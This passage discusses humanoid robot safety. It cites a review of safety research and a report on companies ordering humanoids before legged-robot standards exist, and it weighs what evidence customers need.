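Published research shows only indirectly how widely these methods are used. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most concerned physical safety, with recent work on avoiding collisions, making robots yield on contact, and coping with faults and falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions, and research was slow to adopt the main safety standards. This suggests that researchers pay more attention to the robot than to the wider system it operates in. But a count of papers can't show how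 often companies write safety cases or use STPA, since much of that work stays private. Surveying engineering teams about who can delay a release, and on what evidence, would be more informative.

Companies are ordering humanoid robots without waiting for the standards. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports large pre-orders for robots from makers such as Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X, and expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI, told him that trust should come from a maker's ability to show how its robots learn from each failure. Cass estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires.

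A record of learning from failures would be good evidence for the claim about updates in a safety case, but it would not show that the robot can fall without hurting anyone or that workers use the lockout. Until the standards for legged robots are ready, customers will have to ask for the evidence themselves. A factory with its own safety engineers will be much better able to judge it than a family buying a robot for its kitchen.
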